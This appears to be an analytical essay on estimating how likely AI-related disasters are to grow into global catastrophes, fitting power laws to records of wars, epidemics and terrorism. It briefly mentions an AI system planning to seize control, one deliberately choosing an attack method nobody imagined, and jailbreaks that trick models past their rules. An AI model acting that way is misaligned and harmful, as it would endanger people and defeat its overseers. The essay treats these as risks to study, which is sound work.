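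Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario in which a robotics company at war with its own government releases a lethal pathogen, keeps a vaccine for its employees, and hopes to bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies. They classify these deaths as intentional because somebody meant to kill some people, much as the law can treat bystanders' deaths in a murder as murder. RAND's much stricter condition requires an actor who wants extinction, so the company would not meet it.

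Defences could still stop an epidemic early. The scenario model's writers think attackers would have a large advantage over defenders, and expect AGI to let attackers release several strains at once or design a pathogen that spreads for a long time before anyone shows symptoms. A commenter replied that early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and rapid vaccine production would still help, and doubted that an AI short of superhuman ability could produce the most frightening pathogens. If defences usually work, most attacks will stay small and α will be large. But if a pathogen can spread despite them, a disaster that has killed a million people may be quite likely to kill hundreds of millions.

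Nuclear war can escalate in a similar way, because each side responds to the other's last attack. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways AI systems in or around nuclear forces, or directed against them, could make escalation more likely. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, governments program "red lines" into fleets of drones. Each automatic response crosses somebody else's line until almost everyone is dead, an outcome no government in the story wanted.

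It is less clear that nuclear war accounts for much of the scenario model's 16.9%. The writers cite Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of a 0.38% chance per year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, with an 11% chance that an exchange causes a severe nuclear winter. Together, these imply about a 0.04% chance of a severe nuclear winter each year, or 3% between 2023 and 2100. The writers think AI would raise the risk considerably, but they don't estimate by how much. A war could also kill a tenth of humanity without causing a severe winter, and the 3% doesn't include that possibility.

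Future nuclear arsenals may also be much larger than today's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely even after a full-scale exchange with current weapons. But it warns that if AI made the world's industrial base orders of magnitude larger, governments could expand their arsenals by a similar factor, which would make a catastrophic winter much more likely.

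## The view that no probability curve for AI disasters can be estimated

Supporters of the other views disagree about the shape of the curve, but they all assume that someone can estimate it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this for human extinction. They accept that unique events can have probabilities, and they don't object to forecasting as research, but they argue that nobody has justified any figure for extinction from AI well enough to base costly policies on it. A forecaster could justify one with past frequencies, theory or a good track record, and they argue that all three fail. Their objections also apply to estimates of the exponent α.

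### Past frequencies, theory and track records

An insurer can estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. The estimate depends on which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that it might vary by only 20% or so. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

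No AI disaster has killed a million people, so there are no data from which to estimate the exponent α above that size. Every value of α comes from forecasts or from another hazard, and which one is used matters far more than it does for car insurance. A disaster that kills a million people is about 15 times as likely to become a global catastrophe if α is about 0.6 (the value for wars) as if α is about 1 (the value for the larger population losses since 1500).

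The objection is weaker for disasters that don't involve loss of control, such as AI-assisted wars and epidemics. Narayanan and Kapoor judge past records by how closely the process that produced them resembles the new one, and by that standard records of war and disease are much better evidence about misuse than about takeover.

Their example of a theory that works is the theory of asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is good reason to trust the single-curve method here, because small and large asteroids obey the same physics. There is no comparable reason to think that a fatal chatbot error and an AI takeover belong on one curve.

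The remaining way to judge forecasters is by their track records. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster overestimates every risk below 1%, sometimes enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that detecting this error reliably would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and a trillion under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading forecasts.

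A floor like this also flattens the curve. If the true probabilities were 10% for a disaster with at least a million deaths and 0.01% for a global catastrophe, α would be just over 1. If a forecaster raised the 0.01% to 1%, the implied α would fall to about 0.35, and no realistic track record would reveal the mistake. This habit could explain some of the flatness in forecasters' curves.

The Forecasting Research Institute's check of 38 resolved tournament questions supports the argument about track records. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. But their mistakes about AI were mostly underestimates of its progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, but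 AI did reach that level by then. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only why forecasters might overestimate the risk. They leave out underestimation because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI.

### A model with one half missing

Risk modellers concede much of this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, reported no consensus on the best methods, even though the code of practice for the EU's AI Act already asks developers to use "state of the art" ones. The paper's precedent is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. That method works if engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which they can't do for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings.

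The modellers reply that a structured guess is better than an unstructured one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) multiplies three quantities: how often something triggers a dangerous sequence of events, the probability that the whole sequence follows, and the harm if it does. Experts estimate the numbers that can't be calculated from historical data.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process. The total loss up to time t is

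X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive independently at an average rate of λ per year. Their sizes are independent draws from a severity distribution G, where G(x) is the probability that a loss is no larger than x. Average yearly loss is therefore λ multiplied by the average size of a loss.

Events larger than x arrive at a rate of λ(1 − G(x)). The earlier conversions between the chance of a global catastrophe and the expected number of smaller disasters used this model, with a power law for G.

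The dispute depends almost entirely on G. The simplest example in *Dark Speculation* is an exponential distribution. If the death tolls of AI disasters followed this distribution with an average of one million, the chance that a disaster killed at least 830 million people would be e^(−830), which is effectively zero.

Since nobody has the data to estimate G, Carpenter and colleagues propose building it from scenarios. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that has never happened. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates its probability over a given period and the losses if it occurs. Keeping the two groups apart lets the underwriters give a frightening but implausible story a very low probability. An agency combines these estimates with data on real events, publishes the result and commissions another story. A US terrorism insurance programme already asks insurers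 to estimate losses from invented attacks.

An invented example shows how scenarios become a curve. Suppose the underwriters consider three:

| Deaths in the scenario | Chance per year | Expected events in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 40 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 900 million | 1 in 5,000 | 0.002 |

Together they imply 0.112 events of at least a million deaths per decade and 0.002 global catastrophes, so the exponent α is about 0.6. If the underwriters changed only the last estimate, to 1 in 50,000, α would rise to 0.94. The method lets critics see and challenge that estimate, but α still depends on a guess about one scenario.

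Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that an analyst who ignores imagined catastrophes will underestimate the risk. The proof assumes that the underwriters' estimates are correct on average, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. The model also requires the average loss to be finite. Deaths meet this requirement because they can't exceed the world population, but the average may be far from the toll of a typical disaster. With α = 0.6 above a million deaths, and any toll above the world population counted as extinction, fewer than 2% of the disasters would account for about three-quarters of the expected deaths.

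Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that real attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new technique, that writers may favour dramatic stories, and that a misaligned AI might deliberately choose a method nobody had imagined.

### Borrowed tails and assumed thresholds

Another way to fill the gap is to borrow a distribution openly. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) starts with losses from a similar process without AI, such as warehouse work done by ordinary robots. It then adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose both ε and the heaviness of the tail, and analysts revise them as data arrive. The result is again a mixture, and analysts could soon correct its first part from ordinary failures but would need extreme failures to correct the second.

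Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive the tail of the loss distribution from a mechanism. In this model, some quantity, perhaps computing power or the intensity of attacks, varies at random. The loss is zero when the quantity is below a threshold, and the system jumps to a harmful state when the quantity is above it. If the loss grows as a power k of the distance past the threshold, and that distance follows a power law with exponent b, then the losses follow a power law with exponent α = b/k.

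So the power law in the result comes from a power law in the assumptions. If the distance had an exponential tail, the losses would not follow a power law. The paper is also inconsistent about where the worst losses occur. Its theorem assumes unlimited damage just past the threshold, but in its main example damage starts small and grows with distance. It uses no data and identifies no real threshold. It is useful here mainly for showing how a long quiet period could come before a catastrophe without making one less likely.

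### Incident and insurance records

Insurers have a practical reason to estimate the probability of extreme losses, since they have to pay for them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to measure AI incidents per unit of use, much as road safety researchers count deaths per mile. Between 2023 and 2025, its index of incidents roughly doubled each year, while its index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period. The fall appeared in 44 of 45 versions of the analysis that left out one or two of the data sources.

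They also see signs that the largest losses are growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, saying that false AI-generated claims had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Since then, families have filed a growing number of wrongful death suits against AI companies.

If both trends are real, the curve is getting flatter and α is falling, because small incidents are becoming rarer per use while large ones are not, or not as quickly. A regulator who watched only the incident rate could see steady improvement while the chance of a global catastrophe rose.

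The evidence for the second trend is weak, however. Total incidents rose almost fourfold over the two years because usage grew so much, and more incidents produce a larger maximum even if the curve keeps its shape. Under a power law, the largest of n losses grows roughly as n^(1/α), so a fourfold increase would make the record loss about four times as large if α = 1 and ten times as large if α = 0.6. The jump from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is much bigger than that, but these are selected cases, not the largest loss in each year.

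A better argument for a heavy tail is that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could harm thousands of customers at once. This is a reason to expect large financial losses, but not mass deaths unless the affected systems control something that can kill people.

Most of the records are not about deaths. The incident index combines press reports, lawsuits, and moderation figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which count harms that the companies prevented. Trout and colleagues say that their ratio shows neither the absolute level of risk nor the distribution of losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses 10,037 public cyber incidents to check its categories of loss, but it declines to estimate how often AI agents will cause claims and leaves out physical harm unless an agent controls the system involved. There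 is also no agreed way to convert other harms into deaths. Saeri and colleagues ask, for example, how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression.

Even a perfect record of deaths would leave the chance of a catastrophe uncertain. Suppose fatal AI incidents followed a power law with α = 0.6 from a single death upward. About 140 incidents would be enough to estimate α to within 0.1. But 830 million deaths is almost nine orders of magnitude more than one, so an error of 0.1 would change the estimated chance that a fatal incident kills that many people by a factor of about eight. And no number of small incidents could show that the same law holds for the largest ones.

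Insurance claims won't provide data for the most severe end of the curve either. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for catastrophes costing more than $50 billion. At $10 million per death, $50 billion is equivalent to 5,000 deaths.

Insurers can sometimes price a risk even when data are scarce. Trout and colleagues describe insurers' pricing of nuclear accidents as remarkably accurate by the 1970s, despite very few losses. But a reactor keeps much the same design for decades. AI agents change much faster: by an estimate Trout and colleagues cite, the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so past losses may be a poor guide to future ones.

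### What refusing a number leaves undecided

Narayanan and Kapoor make some judgments about probability themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the label. That puts their limit for optimism at roughly 0.015%, which requires a view about which risks are small, though it is not a forecast. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain.

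Their best defence is that a government cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants the limit must prove the danger. Someone can hold this rule about the burden of proof without secretly estimating the risk. The rule is a reasonable way to decide whether to ban the open release of AI models.

This view is much less helpful when a government must choose how much to prepare. Vaccine factories that could contain an epidemic with a million deaths might be far too small for one that threatens 830 million. A government that builds only for the smaller epidemic is acting as if the larger one is too unlikely to justify the cost, even if nobody has estimated its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A government can adopt these without estimating the risk, but if it adopts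 no others, it gives up every measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is substantial.

Another commenter argued that AI has no baseline level of risk without precautions, because developers work on control as part of making a useful product. Scientists can estimate such a baseline for asteroids by assuming that nobody will try to deflect one. For AI, there may be a different probability curve for each set of precautions rather than a single curve to estimate.

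For these reasons, any α for AI disasters should be a wide range. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends that modellers state how confident they are in each estimate. But even a wide range can rule out some combinations of estimates. With α = 1, a 5% chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 requires about 1.8 disasters a year that each kill at least a million people. There have been none in the four years since ChatGPT's release, which rules out any steady rate above about 0.75 a year with 95% confidence. Someone who wants to keep both α = 1 and the 5% chance has to argue that the rate will rise steeply.

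## What the records of wars, epidemics and terrorism show about the curve

Unlike AI disasters, wars and epidemics have killed a million people many times, and researchers have fitted power laws to both. Lewis Fry Richardson began this work by studying wars between 1820 and 1945, and found that the number of wars falls as a power of the death toll. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* concludes that catastrophic wars do not differ statistically from small ones, because one formula gives the likelihood of both. The single-curve view depends on this conclusion.

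### How researchers fit a tail

Most records follow a power law only above some size, so a researcher first chooses a threshold. If it is too low, it lets in small events that bend away from the line. If it is too high, it leaves too few events to measure a slope. The usual estimate of the tail exponent is then

α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

where n is the number of events above the threshold x_min and each xᵢ is a death toll. In words, α is one divided by the average logarithm of how many times each event exceeds the threshold. The standard error is about α/√n.

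In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) fitted a power law to the battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The best threshold was 7,061 deaths, which left 51 wars. The density exponent was 1.53, so α is 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07.

The next step is to check whether a power law is plausible. The researcher simulates many data sets from the fitted curve and counts how many lie at least as far from it as the real data do. For wars, 78% of the simulated data sets did, so the record is consistent with a power law. Other curves might fit just as well, so a careful study also tries a lognormal or a truncated curve.

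The Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, contributes only about 8% of the sum in the formula, and leaving it out would raise α to about 0.57. Much smaller wars largely determine the exponent. But the fitted curve implies fewer than four wars with a million battle deaths in the 180 years, so the record is a weak test of the curve at the scale of a global catastrophe.

### Wars

With α = 0.53, the formula 830^(−α) gives a war that kills a million people a 2.8% chance of killing 830 million. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) reports that earlier work on wars put the density exponent at about 2. This corresponds to a tail exponent of α = 1, which would lower the chance to 0.12%.

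Counts of battle deaths leave out most civilians. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) counted both soldiers and civilians killed in 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, including mass killings by a few dictatorships. They estimated ξ, which is 1/α, at 1.50 to 1.59. This corresponds to an α of 0.63 to 0.67, and to a 1.1% to 1.5% chance that a conflict that kills a million people kills a tenth of humanity. The result was nearly the same whether they used the recorded tolls or scaled each one up to today's population.

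Because no war can kill more people than exist, they also stretched the scale so that a toll equal to the whole population became infinite, then fitted the power law to the stretched tolls. For a population H, a toll Y becomes roughly −H ln(1 − Y/H). A toll of 10% of the population becomes 10.5%, and a toll of 99% becomes about 460%.

The stretching barely changed α, because no recorded conflict came near the ceiling. The worst, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms, killed 19% of humanity over several decades. But the stretching does matter beyond the 10% threshold. At α = 0.63, a war that has killed 10% of humanity has a 24% chance of killing 99% under a pure power law, and a 9% chance under the stretched version. The data provide no basis for choosing between these figures, because the difference comes entirely from the assumed shape of the ceiling.

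### Epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applies the same method to 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. Only 25 of them lie above the paper's threshold of 200,000 deaths. The paper estimates ξ = 1.62, so α is about 0.62 and the chance that an epidemic that reaches a million deaths goes on to reach 830 million is 1.6%. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, and changing ξ by that much in either direction puts this chance as low as 0.2% or as high as 4.3%.

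Their table of epidemics gives a cruder check. Scaled to today's population, 32 of the 72 epidemics killed at least a million people, and two of those, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, each killed more than two billion. That is 6% of the 32, well above 1.6%, but if the true rate were 1.6%, chance would still produce two or more about 9% of the time. The death tolls are also very uncertain, with estimates for the Plague of Justinian running from 25 million to 100 million.

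Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputed the power law. A lognormal distribution fitted all 72 epidemics well, and samples simulated from it reproduced the patterns that were Cirillo and Taleb's main evidence. A power law did about as well only for the 21 largest epidemics, which each killed more than about 350,000 people. The power law's exponent also rose as Corral raised the threshold, as it would if the true curve were lognormal.

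The estimated chance that an epidemic that kills a million people goes on to kill 830 million depends more on the minimum death toll for including epidemics in the fit than on the type of curve. Corral's lognormal gives about 1.4%, close to Cirillo and Taleb's 1.6%. But Corral also reports a power law fitted to every epidemic above 33,000 deaths, which has an α of 0.34 and gives 10%.

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) concedes that a power law is the more cautious assumption for managing risk. It also says that statistics from old epidemics have limited relevance today, unless people repeat the mistakes of the Middle Ages.

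Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoided the earliest records by using 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped there because vaccines and treatments later changed how epidemics end. Their α is 0.71, which would give a chance of 0.8%. But they measured deaths per year as a share of world population, so this is the chance that an epidemic that kills at least a million people a year kills at least 830 million a year. An epidemic with fewer deaths per year could also kill a tenth of humanity within five years.

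Marani and colleagues kept the shape of the curve fixed but let the number of new epidemics vary, because that number had changed ninefold over the period. If new epidemics kept starting at the 2000 to 2019 rate, one as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about once in 400 years. Extending the curve gives an epidemic that kills 10% of humanity in a single year about once in 3,100 years. In a conference summary, they estimated that pandemics that kill most of humanity occur less than 12,000 years apart on average, assuming that a vaccine takes a year.

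More recent epidemics give a steeper curve. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) found an α of 1.05 for outbreaks between 1960 and 2015 that killed more than 300 people. That would cut the chance that an epidemic that kills a million people kills a tenth of humanity to about 0.09%. However, a test for a single outlier gave a p-value of 0.002, so at least one epidemic was probably too large to fit the same curve. Sornette called such outliers dragon-kings, and they make the steep exponent a poor guide to the worst cases.

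### Terrorism

Terrorist attacks have a much thinner tail. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch studied attacks from 1968 to 2006, and 547 of them killed at least 12 people. The density exponent for deaths was 2.38, so α is 1.38. They could reject a lognormal distribution.

The deadliest attack in the data, on the World Trade Center in 2001, killed 2,749 people. The calculation starts at a million deaths, more than 360 times as many, which is far outside the record. Taken literally, the curve implies a million-death attack about once in 430,000 years. Such an attack would have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of killing 830 million people.

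| Record | Period | Fitted above | α | Chance that a million-death event reaches 830 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, battle deaths (Clauset) | 1823–2003 | 7,061 deaths | 0.53 | 2.8% |
| Conflicts, all deaths (Cirillo and Taleb) | AD 1–2015 | 25,000 deaths | 0.63–0.67 | 1.1–1.5% |
| Epidemics (Cirillo and Taleb) | 429 BC–2020 | 200,000 deaths | 0.62 | 1.6% |
| Epidemics, deaths per year (Marani and colleagues) | 1600–1945 | 0.0001% of humanity a year | 0.71 | 0.8% |
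| Epidemics (*Multiple Outlier Detection*) | 1960–2015 | 300 deaths | 1.05 | 0.09% |
| Terrorist attacks (Clauset and colleagues) | 1968–2006 | 12 deaths | 1.38 | 0.009% |

*The threshold for conflicts applies to recorded tolls. For tolls scaled to today's population it is 145,000.*

### Steinhardt's catalogue

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, compiled the catalogue in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. It pools wars, famines, epidemics and other causes, and measures each death toll as a share of the world population at the time. Since 1500, eleven events have killed at least 1% of humanity in under ten years. The catalogue's rates imply an α of about 0.6 for death tolls between 0.1% and 1% of humanity, and 1 for those between 1% and 10%.

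A million deaths is 0.012% of humanity today, which is below the catalogue's range. If α = 0.6 also holds for events that small, a million-death event has about a 0.7% chance of becoming a global catastrophe.

But the rate at 10%, once in five centuries, is an extrapolation. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Steinhardt fitted the line with α = 1 to the events above 1% and extended it to 10%. Steinhardt lists all 17 fast events above 1%, including those before 1500. The largest since 1500 was the Second World War, at 3.1%. Only the Plague of Justinian (14.9%) and the Black Death (27.2%) passed 10%. Two in about 2,000 years is half the extrapolated rate.

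The formula for α gives 1.4 for all 17 events and 2.7 for the 11 since 1500. The two plagues account for almost half of the sum, so a couple of extreme events largely determine the estimate in this catalogue, unlike in the war data.

An exponent that rises with event size could be a sign of truncation, but the limit set by the world population cannot explain this rise. If α were 1 and the curve stopped at 100% of humanity, the measured exponent would be 1.004 between 0.1% and 1% of humanity, and 1.04 between 1% and 10%. The catalogue's curve bends at much smaller shares, where the limit has almost no effect.

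Steinhardt suggests two other explanations. The true curve may be lognormal, or historians may have missed the smaller events. If α were 1 throughout, the catalogue would have to be missing about 60% of the events that killed at least 0.1% of the world's population. In 1500 that was about half a million people, and a famine of that size could easily have left no good record. Such gaps are harder to believe for the twentieth century, when 0.1% was two million people or more.

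### Missing records and the calm since 1950

Missing records affect the estimated frequency of disasters more than they affect α. Cirillo and Taleb removed up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random, 100,000 times, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of cases. But historians miss small and remote events rather than random ones, which makes the curve look flatter than it is.

The largest death tolls may also be wrong. China's An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, usually said to have killed 13 million people, ranks third in Steinhardt's list. Cirillo and Taleb think the true number could be a tenth of that. The estimate relies on tax censuses, which may have counted fewer people after the rebellion partly because there were fewer tax collectors to count them.

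Large disasters have been rarer since about 1950. Steinhardt counts nine famines that killed at least 0.1% of humanity in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second half. For major wars, the counts are five in the first half and one in the second. If the rates had not changed, the chance of a drop at least this large would have been about 1% for famines and 11% for wars. The decline in famines is therefore probably real, and better food production and storage would explain it, but the decline in wars could be luck.

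More detailed tests of wars give the same result. Clauset found that 19 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began between 1823 and 1939, and five began between 1940 and 2003. In simulations where the risk of war never changed, 62% of histories contained a period at least as long and as quiet as the one from 1940 to 2003. The quiet would have to last about a century beyond 2003 to be strong evidence that the world has become safer. Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts with at least five million deaths were 93 years apart on average, so 60 years without one is little evidence that the world has become safer.

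### Two extrapolations to extinction

When a power law's α is below 1, the few largest disasters account for most of the expected deaths. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson therefore argued for preparing for disasters that almost nobody survives, for example by building refuges.

Clauset's curve implies a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War about once in 161 years. A war with 8.3 billion deaths, equal to the world population, would be 500 times as large and, at α = 0.53, about 27 times as rare, or once in roughly 4,300 years. But the curve is for battle deaths, and no war has put anything close to a billion soldiers in the field. Wars must become rarer than the curve implies long before battle deaths reach the size of the world population. The extrapolation makes sense only if civilian deaths keep rising in proportion.

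Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie made a more specific estimate in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They assumed one biological attack a year, at least one death per attack, and an α of 0.5. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then (5 × 10⁹)^(−0.5), or about 14 in a million. They guessed that a tenth of attacks on that scale would end in extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of about 1.4 in a million.

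An α of 0.5 matches Clauset, Young and Gleditsch's estimate for chemical and biological attacks, but that estimate is based on only 19 attacks. It counts injuries together with deaths and uses too high a figure for the largest attack, the sarin gas attack in Tokyo. Its standard error is 0.2, and changing α by that amount multiplies or divides the chance of five billion deaths by 87, so this method can hardly distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one.

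*AGI catastrophe and takeover* uses a similar power-law estimate for biological attacks as one of its benchmarks for known extinction risks. The weighted average of those benchmarks, which also include asteroids and supernovas, is about 0.005% over fifty years.

### Whether pooled hazards form one curve

A record that pools many hazards can follow a power law even if none of the hazards does. Suppose each hazard has its own typical death toll and an exponential tail, so that events far above the typical toll almost never happen. If the typical tolls vary widely enough, the pooled record can be a power law. (This is exact in the tail if the reciprocals of the typical tolls follow a gamma distribution.) The exponent then describes how much the hazards differ, and can't be used to predict whether a disaster that has killed a million people will keep growing, because that depends on the kind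 of disaster.

Steinhardt's 17 events, which are eight famines, five epidemics and four wars, look like a pool of this sort. None of the famines killed more than 1.7% of humanity, and both events above 10% were epidemics. Taken separately, the famines have an α of about 3.8, the wars 1.5 and the epidemics 0.66, so Steinhardt's α of 1 may not describe any actual hazard. These samples are tiny, but the figure for epidemics is close to what Cirillo and Taleb, and Marani and colleagues, found with many more events.

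The terrorism data show how a difference in exponents can change which attacks are more common at larger sizes. For deaths and injuries together, α is 1.52 for explosives and 0.5 for chemical and biological weapons. The data include 4,869 attacks with explosives and only 19 with chemical or biological weapons. But if both lines continued, chemical and biological attacks would become more common than bombings above about 6,700 casualties, and would outnumber them by about 160 to one at a million casualties. A single line fitted to all attacks would mostly reflect bombs and guns, which have little to do with the risk of a million deaths.

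But pooling is not the whole explanation, because Clauset, Young and Gleditsch still found a power law within each type of weapon. *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* (Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel, 2018) reports similar regularities among the attacks of individual terrorist organizations. These events are small, but they show that a power law can arise within one kind of violence.

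*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* proposes escalation as the mechanism behind large wars. It tracked battle deaths year by year from 1946 to 2008 and found that large wars usually intensify after they begin, rather than starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. In any further year of fighting, a war has about a 10% chance of becoming at least roughly twice as deadly and a 1% chance of becoming at least ten times as deadly. For wars between states, these odds seem not to depend on how deadly the war already is, a condition the single-curve view relies on.

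Civil wars, unlike wars between states, tend to de-escalate once annual battle deaths pass about 500, perhaps because a single country runs short of recruits or money. So even two kinds of war follow different curves. But the evidence that wars between states never de-escalate in this way is thin, since only 18 of them in the data lasted more than a year.

### What a forecaster can borrow for AI

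For disasters in which AI makes an ordinary war or epidemic more likely, an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 is a reasonable starting point. With an α in that range, a mid-sized disaster has about a 1% to 3% chance of becoming a global catastrophe.

The terrorism exponent is much less safe to apply to AI. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) offers one explanation for it, in which terrorist cells merge and break up, and larger cells carry out deadlier attacks. This model predicts an α of 1.5, close to the measured 1.38. If AI let a few people do what once took a large organization, severity would no longer depend on group size and the explanation would fail. AI could also lead attackers to use pathogens instead of bombs, and the relevant exponent might then be nearer 0.5 than 1.38.

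Even for wars, the historical record may understate the probability of the largest disasters. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could not reach Australia or the Americas, whereas a modern war could involve everyone. So for most of the period on record, even the largest possible war would have killed far fewer people than the whole world population. If the exponent partly reflects those old limits, it makes the curve too steep for the present.

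No hazard in these records makes plans, as an AI system trying to take control might. Steinhardt argues that AI shares properties with past causes of catastrophe, since it can copy itself like a pathogen and could coordinate like an army. Steinhardt expects AI to add about 10 percentage points to the 5% historical chance of losing a tenth of humanity in 25 years. That addition is a judgment rather than the result of a fitted curve.

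The borrowed exponents can still be used to test a forecast. Experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, assuming rapid progress. If α is between 0.53 and 0.71, that forecast implies about two to six AI disasters with at least a million deaths by then. Conflicts of that size have occurred about every 34 years in Cirillo and Taleb's data, and epidemics about every 19 years since 1850, if COVID-19 counts. At those rates, wars and epidemics together would cause about two such disasters by 2050. Anyone who accepts both the forecast and the historical curve must therefore expect AI to cause million-death disasters at least as often as wars and epidemics together do now.

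## Biological attacks and accidents helped by AI

An epidemic is one of the few ways for a handful of people to kill a million others, or a tenth of humanity, because a pathogen copies itself after release. The death toll depends on how easily the pathogen passes between people, what share of the infected it kills, and how quickly everyone else responds, rather than on the attackers' money or numbers.

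The same act can therefore lead to disasters of very different sizes. Suppose an epidemic infects half the world, or about 4.15 billion people. It kills a million people if about 1 in 4,000 of those infected die, and 830 million if one in five do. The death toll also depends on the response, which starts late. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that people have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge populations quickly, and he expects much of the damage to happen before they do.

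### Two pandemics that may have started by accident

The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, so many researchers suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. A common estimate of its death toll is 700,000, just short of a mid-sized disaster, but that would be about 1.4 million if scaled to today's population. COVID-19 caused about 20 million excess deaths over three years, according to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). A global catastrophe would have required about 40 times as many deaths. Whether the COVID-19 virus came from animals or a laboratory is still disputed.

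If both pandemics began with human error, accidents have caused something close to a mid-sized disaster about every 25 years since 1977, without any help from AI. If neither did, the rate is zero. Bridget Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* how the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) handled this uncertainty. An epidemic would count as 0.3 of an event if a panel of experts thought there was a 30% chance that it came from a laboratory. On that basis, the tournament's biorisk experts expected 0.5 laboratory escapes with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, and its superforecasters expected 0.68.

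AI could make accidents more common by helping more people do risky research, even if none of them means harm. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude for biological research that worried the company enough to block it. Most forecasting work on AI and biology has concentrated on terrorists rather than accidents.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

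The largest survey on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming that AI had reached certain abilities. The right-hand column below assumes the same annual risk in every year from 2027 to 2050.

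| Condition | Median expert's annual risk | Chance of at least one by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 7% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 30% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 26% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 9% |

The safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. They include protection against "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% forecast applies if these measures are adopted. Amodei noted in January 2026 that no US federal rule required such screening.

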